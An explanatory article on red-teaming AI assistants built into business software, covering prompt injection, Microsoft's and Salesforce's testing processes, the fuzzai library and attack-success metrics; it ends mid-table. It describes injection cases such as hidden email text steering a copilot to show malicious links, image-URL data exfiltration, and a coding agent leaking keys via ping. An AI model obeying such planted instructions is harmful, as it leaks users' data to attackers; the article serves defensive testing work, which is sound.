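# Adversarial Testing of AI Assistants Built into Business Software

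## What is an embedded AI assistant, and what does adversarial testing of one involve?

An embedded AI assistant is a language-model program inside a larger business application. It reads the application's data and may act in the application with the same permissions as the user. Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works inside Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs, is among the best documented. Salesforce, which sells customer databases to sales and support departments, has one called Service Replies that drafts answers for support staff while they chat with customers. Resource-planning and service-desk systems now come with similar assistants.

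Adversarial testing, which practitioners mostly call red teaming, means deliberately attacking or misusing such an assistant, as a criminal or a careless employee would, to find its failures before anyone else does. Vendors have to repeat the tests as they change the product, because each new feature, data source, or underlying model can introduce a new vulnerability.

These assistants are hard to secure because they have an insider's access to mail, files and records but also read text written by strangers. Most of the attacks that testers try depend on that combination, which is easiest to see by following a single request.

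### The path of one request

Suppose an account manager opens her mail program and asks the assistant what a customer has written this week and how she should reply. Her question goes first to an orchestrator, ordinary software that coordinates the later steps. Copilot's orchestrator also runs safety checks and logs the exchange for auditors, according to Microsoft's *Privacy and protections*.

The orchestrator then looks for material relevant to the question, a step known as retrieval, or "grounding" in vendors' terms. Microsoft's *What information does Copilot use to answer my prompt* lists work data such as emails, files, chats and meetings, then the public web, then whatever the user attaches. Microsoft stresses in its architecture guide for administrators that Copilot fetches only what the signed-in user may already open. However, this rule doesn't restrict who wrote the material. Anyone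 who knows the account manager's address can email her, and the assistant may then fetch the message because she is allowed to read it. Retrieval is therefore the main place where outsiders' text enters, whether as emails, shared documents, web pages or support tickets.

The orchestrator then assembles the prompt, the text that goes to the model. Salesforce's *Follow the Prompt Journey*, a training unit for the company's customers, works through an example for a credit-card firm. In the template, the model is described as an agent at the firm, given the client's name, address and history, and forbidden to make specific suggestions. The client's chat message comes next, followed by an extract from a help article. The prompt therefore combines text from the firm, the client and the article's writer. Before it is sent, Salesforce can replace names and card details with placeholders, and it adds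 an instruction not to answer without supporting data. The placeholders hide the client's identity from the model's supplier but leave the rest of the client's wording unchanged, so an instruction slipped into the chat message could still reach the model, and the defensive instruction is only another passage in the same prompt.

The model returns either an answer or a request to use a tool, and filters check both its input and its output. An input classifier may look for text that resembles known attacks. For output, Microsoft's application card for Copilot lists content classifiers and checks for security, compliance and privacy. Salesforce scans prompts and responses for toxic language and keeps an audit trail of each step, according to its *Meet the Einstein Trust Layer*.

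A tool is any function that the model can call through the application, such as searching, updating a record, sending a message or executing code. Tool calls matter to testers for two reasons. The result of a call is added to the prompt, so text written by outsiders can enter again partway through a task. A call can also send data out, for instance by writing it to a place that the public can read.

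Data can also leave when the application displays the answer. Microsoft (2025), in an account of its own defences, explains that if the answer contains an image whose web address points to an attacker's server, the user's browser fetches the image automatically, which sends the attacker any stolen data included in the address. A link works the same way, but the user has to click it. Some applications require a person to act at this last step. Copilot in Outlook, for example, can draft an email, but the user has to approve and send it.

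### Why a document can give orders

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. In a direct injection, the attacker is the user and types the instructions into the assistant. In an indirect injection, the attacker plants them in content that somebody else's assistant will read. The term overlaps with "jailbreaking", but *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) distinguishes jailbreaking, which gets a model to break its safety policy, from injection, which gets it to treat an attacker's content as instructions and may involve no offensive output. For example, an injection could make an assistant forward a contract to the wrong address.

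Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, a nearly thirty-year-old attack in which a visitor types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Developers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database engine never interprets the text as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C warns that the comparison misleads people because language models have no equivalent fix. A database treats commands and data differently, but a model processes both as text from which to predict the next token, or word fragment. In his example, a recruiter's tool uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it, which the model may follow.

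Developers use tags to mark each part of a prompt as system instructions, the user's words, the model's own reasoning or the output of a tool. Training teaches the model to use tool output as information, not to follow instructions in it. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models rely on the tags to distinguish these parts. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different tags and trained a simple classifier to tell, from the model's internal activations, which tag a passage had carried. Because the text was identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. They then ran it on a short conversation about gardening. With correct tags, it gave the model's reasoning passages an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. The figure was 83% with all the tags removed, and 85% with the whole conversation tagged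 as the user's words. In this test, the model's internal representation of a passage as reasoning depended on the style of the writing and hardly at all on the tags.

That case study used one small open model, gpt-oss-20b, though the researchers report the same pattern in other models. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the measured confusion was lowest and 70% when it was highest. It seems that an agent can give an email some of a user's authority if the email sounds like a user giving orders.

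*Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) introduced the first quantitative measure of how well a model separates instructions from data, and found that none of nine leading models had a dedicated mechanism for doing so. Rewording the prompts and retraining the models did not produce reliable separation without making the models less useful.

It is harder to say how serious this is in practice. Ordinary injections mostly fail against recent models. In one experiment by Ye and colleagues, they succeeded in 0–2% of attempts on every model but one, where they succeeded in 26%. The researchers suspect that models have memorised familiar attacks and would do worse on unfamiliar ones. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences that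 rely on the model. It recommends confining the model, as an operating system confines an unknown program, rather than trusting it. Vendors already plan for some attacks to succeed. Microsoft's *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks* tells developers to expect this and to layer their defences.

Those layers are either probabilistic or deterministic. A probabilistic defence, such as a classifier or a warning in the prompt, lowers the chance that an attack works. A deterministic defence, such as a rule that the application never loads images from unknown servers, holds whatever the model does, provided that the programmers wrote it correctly. Testers therefore look for bugs in deterministic defences and estimate how often attacks get past probabilistic ones.

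### Describing an attack

Reports of AI failures are often vague about what went wrong and where. Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's own products, describes every attack in five parts. Its introductory example is a copilot that summarises a user's emails.

| Part | Meaning | In the email example |
|---|---|---|
| System | The whole application or model under test | A copilot that summarises a user's emails |
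| Actor | The person whom the testers imitate | A scammer |
| Tactics and techniques | The stages of the attack and the methods used in each | Indirect prompt injection: the scammer sends an email with hidden text that directs the copilot to show a malicious link |
| Weakness | The flaw that makes the attack possible | The model struggles to tell system instructions from the user's data |
| Impact | The harm that follows | Stolen data or malware, if the user clicks |

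Splitting the attack this way shows where a repair would act. A filter on incoming mail interferes with the technique, while stripping unknown links from answers removes the impact but leaves the weakness, which the next scammer may use in another way. The table also shows how much depends on the system. If this copilot could send mail, the scammer would no longer need the user to click on anything. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang similarly point out that text that does nothing in an isolated chatbot can be dangerous in an agent that can write to a database.

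The word "actor" is deliberately neutral, because Microsoft's testers also imitate ordinary users who run into a failure by accident. For example, an employee might ask how the bonus scheme works and receive an answer based on a spreadsheet of colleagues' salaries, which someone in personnel had shared with the whole company by mistake. Every permission check would pass, because the weakness is in the sharing settings. The impact is a breach of privacy, and a tester who tried only hostile prompts would probably never find the weakness.

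### Faults outside the model

Each product that embeds a model needs its own testing, even though testing the model once, thoroughly, for all product teams would be much cheaper. Testing only the model misses flaws in the product's other software. In one of the red team's cases, a generative AI service that processed video used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common open-source program for converting media files. The old version had a server-side request forgery flaw, which lets an outsider make a server send requests on the outsider's behalf, including to internal machines the outsider could not reach directly. An attacker could exploit it just by uploading a specially made video file. No test of the model would have found the flaw, because the model had no part in it. The service's developers updated FFmpeg and moved it into an isolated environment without network access.

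More often the model and the surrounding software fail together. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, in which instructions hidden in a code file led the assistant to read secret keys and send them out. The developers had required human approval for many commands that could contact unknown machines, but their list of permitted commands mistakenly included ping, a basic network utility, which let the assistant send the keys.

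Copilot has had the same problem recently. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that in December 2026 researchers at Cato AI Labs disclosed three ways a malicious email could make the assistant leak data, all of which Microsoft had already patched. The data leaked through images, generated documents and the tool that runs code, so each route needed its own fix.

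### Red teaming and benchmarking

A benchmark measures harms that people have already defined, using a shared dataset, so two models tested on the same few hundred requests get roughly comparable scores. Red teaming searches one particular product, with its own data and tools, for harms that nobody has defined yet. It takes more human effort, and its results are harder to compare because two teams attacking the same assistant for a week will find different problems. If a team finds nothing, the assistant may be sound, or the team may have been unlucky or short of ideas.

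Vendors need both red teaming and benchmarks. No benchmark could have contained the outdated video component, and when a model gains a new ability, no dataset exists at first for the harms that come with it. But a red team's discovery is a single event, so a manager can't tell from it whether the problem occurs once in ten attempts or once in ten thousand. Microsoft distinguishes the two for this reason in its card for Copilot, defining red-team testing as a way to identify risks, "distinct from systematic measurement of risks".

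### The machinery of a release

Findings are useful to a vendor when they can affect what it ships. A release pipeline is the series of automated steps that take each software change through to release. Chandramouli, in a publication of the US standards institute NIST, lists the typical stages as build, test, package and deploy. For an embedded assistant, a change may be new code, a reworded system prompt or a different model.

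Before customers get a new version, it usually runs in a staging environment, a copy of the service with invented data and no real users. Testers can attack it there without hurting anyone, but the tests are less realistic because a made-up mailbox lacks the clutter and odd sharing settings of a real one. Production is the live service, where customers have their own data, settings and permissions.

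A regression test is a test that engineers rerun on every change to see whether a fault they fixed has come back. In the email example, the test would place a similar message in a test mailbox, prompt the assistant for a summary and check whether the link appears. A release gate is a check that a version must pass before it moves to the next stage. Some gates stop the release automatically, and others send the decision to a person.

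For attacks on a language model, the gate usually needs a number. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the forbidden result:

attack success rate = successful attempts ÷ all attempts

If 3 attempts in 100 succeed, the success rate is 3%. The rate depends on both the assistant and the attacks chosen, so weak attacks will make almost any assistant look secure.

Testers also need a way to decide which attempts succeeded, which they call the judge. The judge can be a simple rule. For example, if testers plant a unique code word in a confidential file, a program can check whether the word reaches an outside server. It is harder to write a rule for whether an answer is misleading or abusive, so testers often use another language model to judge that, and it also makes mistakes. Microsoft's *AI Red Teaming Agent*, the manual for an automated attack service built on the company's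 open-source toolkit PyRIT, warns that the service's model-based scoring can vary between runs and raise false alarms, and advises reviewing the results before acting on them.

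## Who tests these assistants, and at which points in the release cycle?

At Microsoft, the engineers who build an assistant usually attack it themselves. A central group measures risks with automated tests, and reviewers look at the results before launch. A small team of specialists, the AI Red Team, tests the products that look most dangerous. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) includes a case study of Copilot Cowork, a feature that went through this process before its general launch in June 2026.

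Cowork is an agent inside Microsoft 365 Copilot, so it carries out multi-step tasks as well as answering questions. A user describes a job in ordinary language, and Cowork can send emails with attachments, schedule meetings and manage calendars to complete it.

### From design to launch

The work starts with threat modelling, in which engineers list what a system can reach, who might attack it and how. Microsoft has updated its method for agents. Engineers now look for misuse of tools, ways an agent could gain permissions it shouldn't have, interference between agents, and memory poisoning, where an attacker gets an assistant to store something false and rely on it later. More than 3,000 engineers attended internal workshops on the new method. Microsoft also requires an impact assessment for every AI product, covering how the product could help or harm different groups of people.

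To decide how much scrutiny a feature needs, someone on the product team answers a short set of factual questions about it, and software uses the answers to assign requirements. Higher-stakes cases go to a Sensitive Use review run by Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, usually because a system could affect people's legal status or life opportunities, injure them physically or psychologically, or restrict their human rights. An office agent doesn't obviously pose any of these risks, but Microsoft says Cowork qualified because of its agentic capabilities. Agents and similar tools made up more than 30% of Sensitive Use cases in the year to June 2026.

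In 2025 the same office started a programme to give product teams early guidance on new abilities that the company did not yet have a policy for, such as long-term memory and operating a computer on the user's behalf.

For Cowork, the Sensitive Use reviewers and the AI Red Team identified the main risks, which were jailbreaks, indirect prompt injection, harmful content, and inaccurate or unreliable behaviour. The product team then tested how well Cowork resisted both kinds of attack, avoided harmful output and kept to its task. Microsoft reports "a higher degree of resistance" but gives no attack success rates and doesn't say what it compared Cowork with. It also doesn't mention any separate testing of the finished feature by specialists such as the red team.

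Microsoft also measures risks centrally. Its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), a voluntary filing to an international reporting scheme, describes the method. One model plays the attacker in simulated conversations with the product, and another labels each conversation, following instructions that human experts wrote. Staff compare the model's labels with labels from people and adjust the instructions to bring the two closer. They then use the labels to calculate how often the product failed. A product team can repeat the measurement after a repair to see whether the failure rate has fallen.

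The Cowork team added its own safeguards. Cowork warns the user when it detects a possible injection, and it asks for approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user already gave permission in the original instructions. Testers would want to probe that exception. If a user has told Cowork to send a report to a colleague, Cowork may not ask for approval, and a malicious document that changed the recipient partway through the task would face one fewer defence.

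Microsoft opened Cowork to members of its Frontier programme in late March 2026 and made it generally available in June. In between, the team collected feedback and checked that the safeguards worked as intended. The Frontier customers were in effect part of the testing, because they used Cowork on real mailboxes.

Testers similarly staged realistic attacks on Browse with Copilot, a feature that carries out tasks on websites, and the team added layers of defence before releasing it first as a preview, according to a summary in Microsoft's *Principles and approach*. A browsing agent is unusually exposed to attack because almost anyone can publish a page for it to read. In Microsoft's *Considerations for safe agentic browsing* (2025), which concerns a preview of this kind of browsing, the developers assume that any untrusted input may contain unsafe instructions. They restrict where the assistant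 gets its data, look for actions that depart from the user's request, and limit what it can reach. Businesses got agentic browsing in May 2026 as a limited preview that worked only on approved sites, according to Microsoft's *New in Edge for Business* (2026). This restriction means the assistant reads text from fewer strangers, but the preview can't reveal much about how it would perform on the open web.

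The AI Red Team retests some products after launch when a new attack technique appears or when an event such as an election makes failures more serious. Other staff handle incidents.

### Who fixes the faults, and who can stop a release

The red team finds faults and the product team repairs them. When Microsoft's own staff discover a vulnerability, they report it directly to the product team, which decides whether it is serious enough to fix. According to Microsoft, reports from outsiders go first to the Microsoft Security Response Center, where experts assess each one, and those that are serious enough go to a product team. The center then verifies the repair, if possible with the person who reported the flaw.

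Microsoft describes no equivalent check on fixes for faults that its own staff find. The red team may well retest its findings in practice, but under the process Microsoft describes, a product team can judge both how serious an internal finding is and whether the team has dealt with it.

Microsoft's clearest account of finding and fixing faults concerns Phi, its family of small language models. Its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) calls the process "break-fix". The AI Red Team attacks a candidate version. The developers use the weaknesses it finds to build new training data, then train the model further and measure it again before the cycle repeats. After several rounds, the Phi 3 models produced on average 75% less harmful content. The developers worked with responsible AI experts to decide when the models were safe enough to release.

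A team that builds an office assistant often uses a model that another group or company trained, so it can't repair a weakness in the model and has to change the instructions, filters or permissions around it.

Before launch, Microsoft's product teams take their plans to responsible AI experts, who add recommendations and requirements. An executive in each division is accountable for following the company's rules, and a council led by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, meets every quarter. Microsoft doesn't say in its public reports which of these people can veto a launch, or what happens when a product team and a reviewer disagree.

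The company does state a few firm rules, though each has a narrow scope:

- For its most capable models, it promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk that it can't sufficiently reduce.
- When it deploys other companies' AI applications, any use that falls into a restricted category "cannot proceed".
- The team behind Ask Microsoft, an assistant that answers customers' questions on the company's websites, runs automated checks of safety and of whether answers match their sources. It halts deployment if the results fall short.

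Only the last of these is a release gate in the ordinary sense, and the teams that develop and deploy the assistant run it themselves. Microsoft has also published RAMPART, a tool for turning red-team findings into tests that run in a release pipeline.

For most products, reviewers depend heavily on the developers' own testing. Microsoft says that the development team generally does the manual red teaming for products the company hasn't designated high risk, and that the launch review looks at this work. A careful reviewer can notice that a team never tried attacks through shared documents, but will have much more trouble noticing that the team tried them badly.

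### How many releases the specialists can attack

Between July 2025 and June 2026, Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release. About 30% of them, or roughly 750, involved agents. It also handled more than 450 Sensitive Use cases. The AI Red Team carried out more than 100 operations in 2025. If each operation had covered a different release, the specialists could have attacked about one release in 25:

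100 operations ÷ 2,500 reviews = 4%

The 2024 figures are more comparable because both cover the same calendar year. Microsoft counted 67 operations and more than 1,300 cases submitted for review, about 5% as many operations as cases. Roughly one release in 20 could therefore have had a specialist operation.

The small drop between the two years is weak evidence of a real decline, because the later calculation compares operations from January to December 2025 with reviews from July 2025 to June 2026. Those periods share only six months. The number of operations had grown by half in a year. If it kept growing at that pace, the red team would have carried out about 120 operations in the year to June 2026, and the share would be back near 5%.

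Operations and reviews also differ in scope. Some operations test models rather than applications. In 2024, they covered every Phi release and every flagship model that Microsoft added to Azure OpenAI, the service through which developers use OpenAI's models. This leaves fewer operations for assistants, though an assistant also benefits when specialists find a weakness in its underlying model. A single operation may also examine a large product whose many features could each have had a separate review. A review may cover only a small change, such as support for another language.

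So the 5% indicates how scarce specialist attention is. Product teams are supposed to attack the other 95% of releases themselves, so those may still have been tested. The sensitive cases alone outnumber the red team's operations by more than four to one, so the team couldn't run a separate operation for each one even if it tested nothing else. Nearly 30% of those cases were systems built for particular customers, whose data and procedures the red team would have to learn from scratch.

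To add to its own testing, Microsoft worked during the year with ten outside firms that have general expertise in AI risks and red teaming, and with eight firms and government institutes that specialise in severe dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Microsoft doesn't say how many of these outside assessments concerned office assistants. It also funds AI safety and security research at 18 university laboratories and hopes to use a wider network of outside experts for future red teaming.

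### When a change calls for another test

A test result applies to the version the testers attacked. Five kinds of change can make that result outdated, and Microsoft's public statements cover some of them better than others.

| Change | What it can alter | What Microsoft says about checking again |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Which attacks succeed | Microsoft received model upgrades as new review cases in 2024 |
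| New system prompt | How reliably the model follows the vendor's rules | Only general reviews apply |
| New tool or ability | How much harm a successful attack can do | Microsoft gave Cowork a Sensitive Use review because it can act for the user |
| New data source | Whose writing reaches the model | Only general reviews apply |
| Wider permissions | Which records and actions an attacker can reach | Engineers consider gains in permission during threat modelling |

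The teams behind Microsoft 365 Copilot assessed its risks before the first release and before each later release cycle, and discussed their approach with responsible AI experts each time. Security reviews usually take place during the initial design, before a release phase or major update, and at least once a year. SAP, which makes resource-planning software, organises its May 2026 *AI Ethics Handbook* by the stages of an AI system's life.

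Scheduled reviews can still miss changes that look minor, such as a reworded system prompt, even though these can change an assistant's behaviour dramatically. When testers checked whether a Phi-4 model would infer sensitive facts about speakers from their voices, such as their personality or country of origin, it did so in 27% of test prompts. Microsoft reports that a system message telling the model not to do this cut the rate to 0.4%. An engineer who later shortened that message to save space could lose most of the improvement without changing the model.

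Data sources cause a similar problem, because customers can often turn them on and off. Until November 2024, administrators could control web search in Microsoft 365 Copilot only through a setting that also affected other features. Microsoft then added a separate switch at customers' request, which administrators can set differently for different groups of users. Individual users can also turn web search off for themselves if their administrator allows it. The switch lets customers keep strangers' web pages out of the assistant, but it also creates more configurations to test. Tests run with web search off don't show whether the assistant can resist instructions on a web page.

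A new review case doesn't guarantee a new round of attacks, even for model upgrades, where Microsoft's practice is clearest. The reviewers might accept evidence from the previous version if the product team argued that little had changed. Microsoft doesn't say how often that happens. Given how much the Phi-4 result changed with one message, it would be safer to rerun at least the automated attacks after any of the five changes, and to add human testers when the assistant can do something new or read from a new kind of source.

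A team may have to retest an unchanged assistant after an attack on someone else's product. When Microsoft confirms a problem in one AI service, for example, it opens companion cases for other services that use similar models.

### Specialists or the product's own engineers

Specialists test many products, so they can reuse methods that worked on earlier ones. While testing the Phi 3.5 models, Microsoft's red teamers found ways past the safeguards by writing in languages and scripts for which models have little training data. They then made these methods a core part of how they test other models and systems. Engineers who work on one English-language sales assistant would have had little reason to try them. Specialists also have time to study attacks such as memory poisoning, which an engineer busy finishing a feature may only have heard of.

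The other argument for a central team is independence. A product team that finds a serious flaw a week before launch has to delay its own work, so it may be tempted to call the flaw minor. Even honest engineers bring the same assumptions to the test that they brought to the design. If they built a ticket summariser in the belief that only employees write tickets, they probably won't test what happens when a customer writes one, while an outsider is more likely to.

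Microsoft's AI Red Team searches for flaws independently of the product teams, but it has less control over the response, because the product team decides what to do with an internal report. A central team would be a stronger check if it also confirmed that the flaws were fixed.

Product engineers can test a change on the day they make it, while a specialist team that runs a hundred operations a year has to choose what to test. Engineers can also test a product's parts separately. When Microsoft's developers tested MAI-Image-1, an image generator, they attacked the model first with its safety filters off and then with them on. This showed them what the model would do without the filters and how much the filters stopped. They then ran their own collection of hostile prompts and added detectors for the cases that got through. After the launch, they built a testing platform for their product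 and used it for the product's successor in spring 2026.

Some failures are visible only to people who know the subject. Before releasing Copilot Health, a consumer service that answers medical questions, Microsoft had more than 250 licensed clinicians and members of the public evaluate it. One danger was that the assistant would answer without asking for missing facts. For instance, a user might mention harmless-sounding calf pain and leave out a recent long-haul flight. A security expert might not think to test that conversation. Similarly, in business software, an accountant would notice that an assistant had posted an invoice to the wrong period, but a red teamer might miss the error if the assistant politely confirmed the posting.

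Salesforce's ethics office works with its offensive security team, which attacks the company's own systems, and they begin with quick tests. The company also runs a bug bounty, which pays outside researchers for the flaws they report, and exercises in which employees try to make its products fail. Employees from sales or personnel may not be good at writing injections, but they are likely to ask the careless questions that real users ask, such as one about the bonus scheme whose answer reveals colleagues' salaries.

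For routine changes, the product's own engineers seem to be the better testers, mainly because nobody else can keep up. But when an assistant can first send mail, remember past conversations or browse the web, its builders have no earlier failures to learn from, so a specialist's experience with other products is worth delaying the release for.

This division depends on sending the right releases to the specialists. At Microsoft, the sorting begins with the product team's answers to those factual questions, which the company designed for people without expertise in AI risks. But an engineer who wrongly believes that outsiders can't write to a data source may answer incorrectly, and the product could then get a lighter review because of the same mistake that makes it vulnerable. Microsoft has added quality controls to the sorting process but doesn't publish how often they catch a misclassified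 release, which would be a better measure of the system's safety than the number of operations.

Microsoft tries to narrow the skill gap by giving product teams the specialists' tools and training. Its automated attack toolkit, PyRIT, generates variations of human-written prompts and scores the responses. Both the AI Red Team and the product teams use automated tools of this kind. They let a product engineer try far more attacks than she could write herself, but someone still has to adapt those attacks to her product's data, tools and users.

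## What does a shared test library contain, and how is it fitted to one product?

A shared test library is a collection of attacks, along with software that varies them and scores the results. Several product teams use it, so an engineer testing a new sales assistant can start from attacks that worked on other products. She will learn little about her own product, though, unless she adapts the attacks to it.

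Salesforce's *Automating the Adversary*, published in November 2024, describes the company's internal library, fuzzai. That year, its security and ethics staff were attacking the first version of its Copilot, since renamed Agentforce, mainly with direct prompt injection. They wanted a program that would reword each attack without changing its meaning. One of the security staff specialised in fuzzers, programs that feed software large numbers of altered inputs until it fails, and saw that the same idea could work on a language model.

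### How fuzzai works

A run starts from seeds, which are example prompts that people have written or collected. Staff exercises are one way to get them. Salesforce's *Red Teaming xGen Text-Generation Model for Safety* describes a hackathon in which more than 100 employees attacked one of the company's own language models over several weeks. They produced thousands of prompts, many about harms that matter mostly to businesses and that few public collections cover, such as revealing customer data. Participants in earlier exercises had disliked copying prompts into a spreadsheet, so this time the chat page recorded everything automatically.

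Mutators then generate variants of the seeds. A mutator is a language model instructed to alter a piece of text, for instance by paraphrasing it or by adding a biased remark to a harmless request. Sometimes the model refuses to alter an attack or answers the request instead of rewording it, and occasionally the attack works on the mutator itself.

A validator looks for these failures and discards them, which changes the attack success rate. Suppose the mutators turn 20 seeds into 300 variants, 100 of which no longer contain an attack, and 20 of the remaining 200 succeed. The success rate is 10% with the validator and about 6.7% without it.

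Without a validator: 20 ÷ 300 ≈ 7%

With a validator: 20 ÷ 200 = 10%

The broken variants could never have succeeded, so counting them makes the assistant look safer than it is.

The surviving variants go to the target, which may be a bare model or a finished product. A product can be harder to connect to, because many products under development have only a screen for people to type into. Engineers may have to write a small program that sends requests and collects answers before they can test at any scale. A judge then labels each response, using labels that each team can define for itself. Finally, fuzzai stores a record of the whole conversation with its labels and any errors, and calculates statistics from those records.

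Teams can use these parts separately. Mutators and validators can run without a target to produce synthetic data for training a detector, and judges can label existing conversations on their own. Salesforce used one of its standard judges, which recognises refusals, to measure how often models refused unsafe images, so that employees didn't have to look at the images. Sharing parts can also spread their faults. If a judge mistakes a polite partial answer for a refusal, every team that uses it will get the same wrong result.

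### Fitting the tests to a call summariser

Salesforce's *Automating the Adversary* and Salesforce AI Research's *How Salesforce Builds Reproducible Red Teaming Infrastructure* (2024) both use a tool that summarises customer service calls as an example of a product that needs its own tests. The second also sets out the data and planning that such a test needs.

The tester would begin by describing the product. Suppose the summariser reads the transcript of a call and the caller's customer record, writes a summary into that record, and can open a task for the refunds department. The callers are strangers, and everything they say reaches the model as text, so an attacker needs only a telephone. This matters more than any technical detail of the model.

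The next step is to work out what could go wrong. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, advise starting from the harm and working backwards to the ways an attacker could cause it. They found that this produces more useful findings than starting from a favourite attack. For the summariser, a plan might look like this:

| Harm | Seed | What the variants change | What counts as a failure |
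|---|---|---|---|
| A refund that nobody approved | The caller speaks to the summariser directly and dictates a promise that the employee never made | Wording, language, position in the call, transcription errors | The summary reports the promise, or a refund task appears |
| Card details in a record that many staff can open | The caller reads out an invented card number to confirm a payment | Pauses, corrections, the employee repeating the number | The number appears in the summary |
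| One customer's data in another's record | The caller claims to manage a second account and asks for its details in the notes | The pretext and the amount of detail requested | A code word planted in the second account appears |
| An employee blamed for a caller's abuse | An angry caller insults a polite employee, with no attack intended | Strength of the insults, interruptions, people talking over each other | The summary attributes the insults to the employee |

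Five seeds for each harm and fifteen variants of each seed would make 300 test calls. The seeds should come from real or realistic service calls. Salesforce considers sales calls an acceptable substitute but rules out the transcript of an online cooking tutorial, which matches the product only in format. A model can then insert the hostile or abusive passages into the transcripts.

Rewording must preserve the details that detection rules search for. If the seed mentions a refund of $480 and a mutator changes it to "a few hundred dollars", a rule that searches summaries for the figure will miss a successful attack. The validator should therefore check that the reworded version still contains the amount, the card number or the code word.

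The plan also needs harmless counterparts, such as a call in which the employee did promise $480. Without them, an assistant that left every refund out of its summaries would pass the first row, even though its summaries would be useless.

Rules can score the first three rows, but a person or a model must judge the fourth, and the tester and the product team have to agree beforehand on how to define what is being judged. For example, a manager may need a summary that quotes an insult when the customer later complains. Salesforce recommends settling such definitions, and the thresholds for failure, before testing begins. After testing, Salesforce reports the faults to the product team and tests again once they are repaired.

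In 2024 Salesforce was developing an agent to automate the early steps. A tester would give it basic documentation for a product, and it would devise attack strategies and write seeds for the mutators. This would save a lot of time on the obvious cases. But documentation records what the engineers believe about their product, so if they've forgotten that callers' words reach the model, the agent will probably miss it too.

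### Why a generic list says little

Most attacks on an off-the-shelf list would fail against the summariser for reasons unrelated to security. For example, an attack meant to make the summariser forward an email can't work because it has no email tool. A report that the summariser resisted 98% of attacks might just mean that 98% of them required actions it couldn't take.

*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) makes the same point with a banking chatbot. They warn that the chatbot's attack success rate can mislead if the attacks have nothing to do with banking, and that it is unsound to compare different applications by this rate alone. They propose calculating one rate for attacks that fit the product's field and another for those that don't, then combining the two. Keeping the rates separate would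 be better, because combining them again lets the results of irrelevant attacks dilute those of relevant ones.

The largest public collection of human-written injections shows how much fitting a library to the product matters. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that researchers at Microsoft and elsewhere ran between December 2024 and April 2025. Contestants wrote emails to a simulated assistant, trying to make it send a message to a particular address without the user's permission. In the hardest level, the message had to include a profit forecast from another email. The 839 participants made 461,640 attempts using 208,095 distinct prompts.

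Only about 29,000 of the 208,095 prompts made the assistant call its email tool, and about 3,000 achieved the full goal while evading the contest's defences. A team that loaded the whole set into a test would mostly be replaying failed attacks.

The organisers then tried the attacks in other settings. Attacks from the collection succeeded against GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, 58% of the time in the original email task and 37% of the time in a simple data-analysis agent that could also send email. The organisers next had a model rewrite successful attacks for different goals. The rewritten attacks worked 28% of the time when the goal was to upload a file and 45% when it was to delete a calendar entry.

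An attack's method of persuasion often works against another product once someone replaces the attack's goal. None of these attacks could have succeeded with their original goals against an assistant that had only a calendar tool, and a tester might have concluded that the assistant was secure. The agents in these experiments were small demonstrations, though, and a commercial product with real filters would probably have stopped more attacks.

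### What Salesforce reported

Fuzzai led to nearly 60 findings across eight Salesforce technologies, including Einstein Copilot and Agentforce for Developers, which suggests the library was useful well beyond the product it was built for. Product teams received all the findings and sorted them by urgency. Salesforce doesn't say how serious the findings were, how many the teams fixed, or how many attempts they took. It also doesn't say how many a person would have found in the same time without fuzzai, so it's unclear how much the library added.

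Salesforce's *Prompt Injection Detection* describes how the company also used fuzzai to improve the detector that looks for injections in users' prompts. Researchers first defined seven kinds of injection relevant to customer databases, such as role-play and attempts to extract the system prompt. They gathered public examples and prompts typical of the company's products, then used mutation to add more to the categories that had too few examples. After each round of training, they attacked the detector with fuzzai and used the results to plan the next round.

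After a handful of rounds, recall had improved by 27% and balanced accuracy by 15%, and the false positive rate was a third of the previous model's. Recall is the share of real attacks that a detector catches, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that it wrongly flags. Balanced accuracy combines them:

balanced accuracy = (recall + share of harmless prompts correctly passed) ÷ 2

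Salesforce gives no starting values and doesn't say whether the percentages are relative or in percentage points. The three figures do constrain each other, however. If they're percentage points, recall rose by 27 and the average by 15, so the share of harmless prompts correctly passed must have risen by about 3:

(27 + 3) ÷ 2 = 15

If the false positive rate fell by 3 percentage points to a third of its old value, it went from about 4.5% to 1.5%, and the new detector would still flag 150 of every 10,000 harmless prompts. If the improvements are relative, the rate would have been higher. With an old recall of 60%, for example, the false positive rate would have fallen from about 10% to about 3%, and the new detector would still miss nearly a quarter of attacks.

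Either way, this was a substantial improvement, at least on whatever prompts Salesforce used for the test. But the detector examines what users type, so we can infer little from the result about indirect injection.

These figures are two years old, and Salesforce doesn't seem to have published newer ones for fuzzai. Its later simulation work has moved towards speech. *Simulating lousy conversations* (2025), Stack Overflow's interview with Salesforce's chief scientist, Silvio Savarese, describes the simulated phone calls the company uses to improve its voice agents, which include hostile callers, interruptions and background noise. Similar tests could supply the fourth row of the summariser's plan, which covers cases where nobody intends an attack.

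### Libraries that anyone can use

A vendor doesn't have to write its own library. PyRIT, garak and Promptfoo are open source, and a large company backs each one.

| | PyRIT | garak | Promptfoo |
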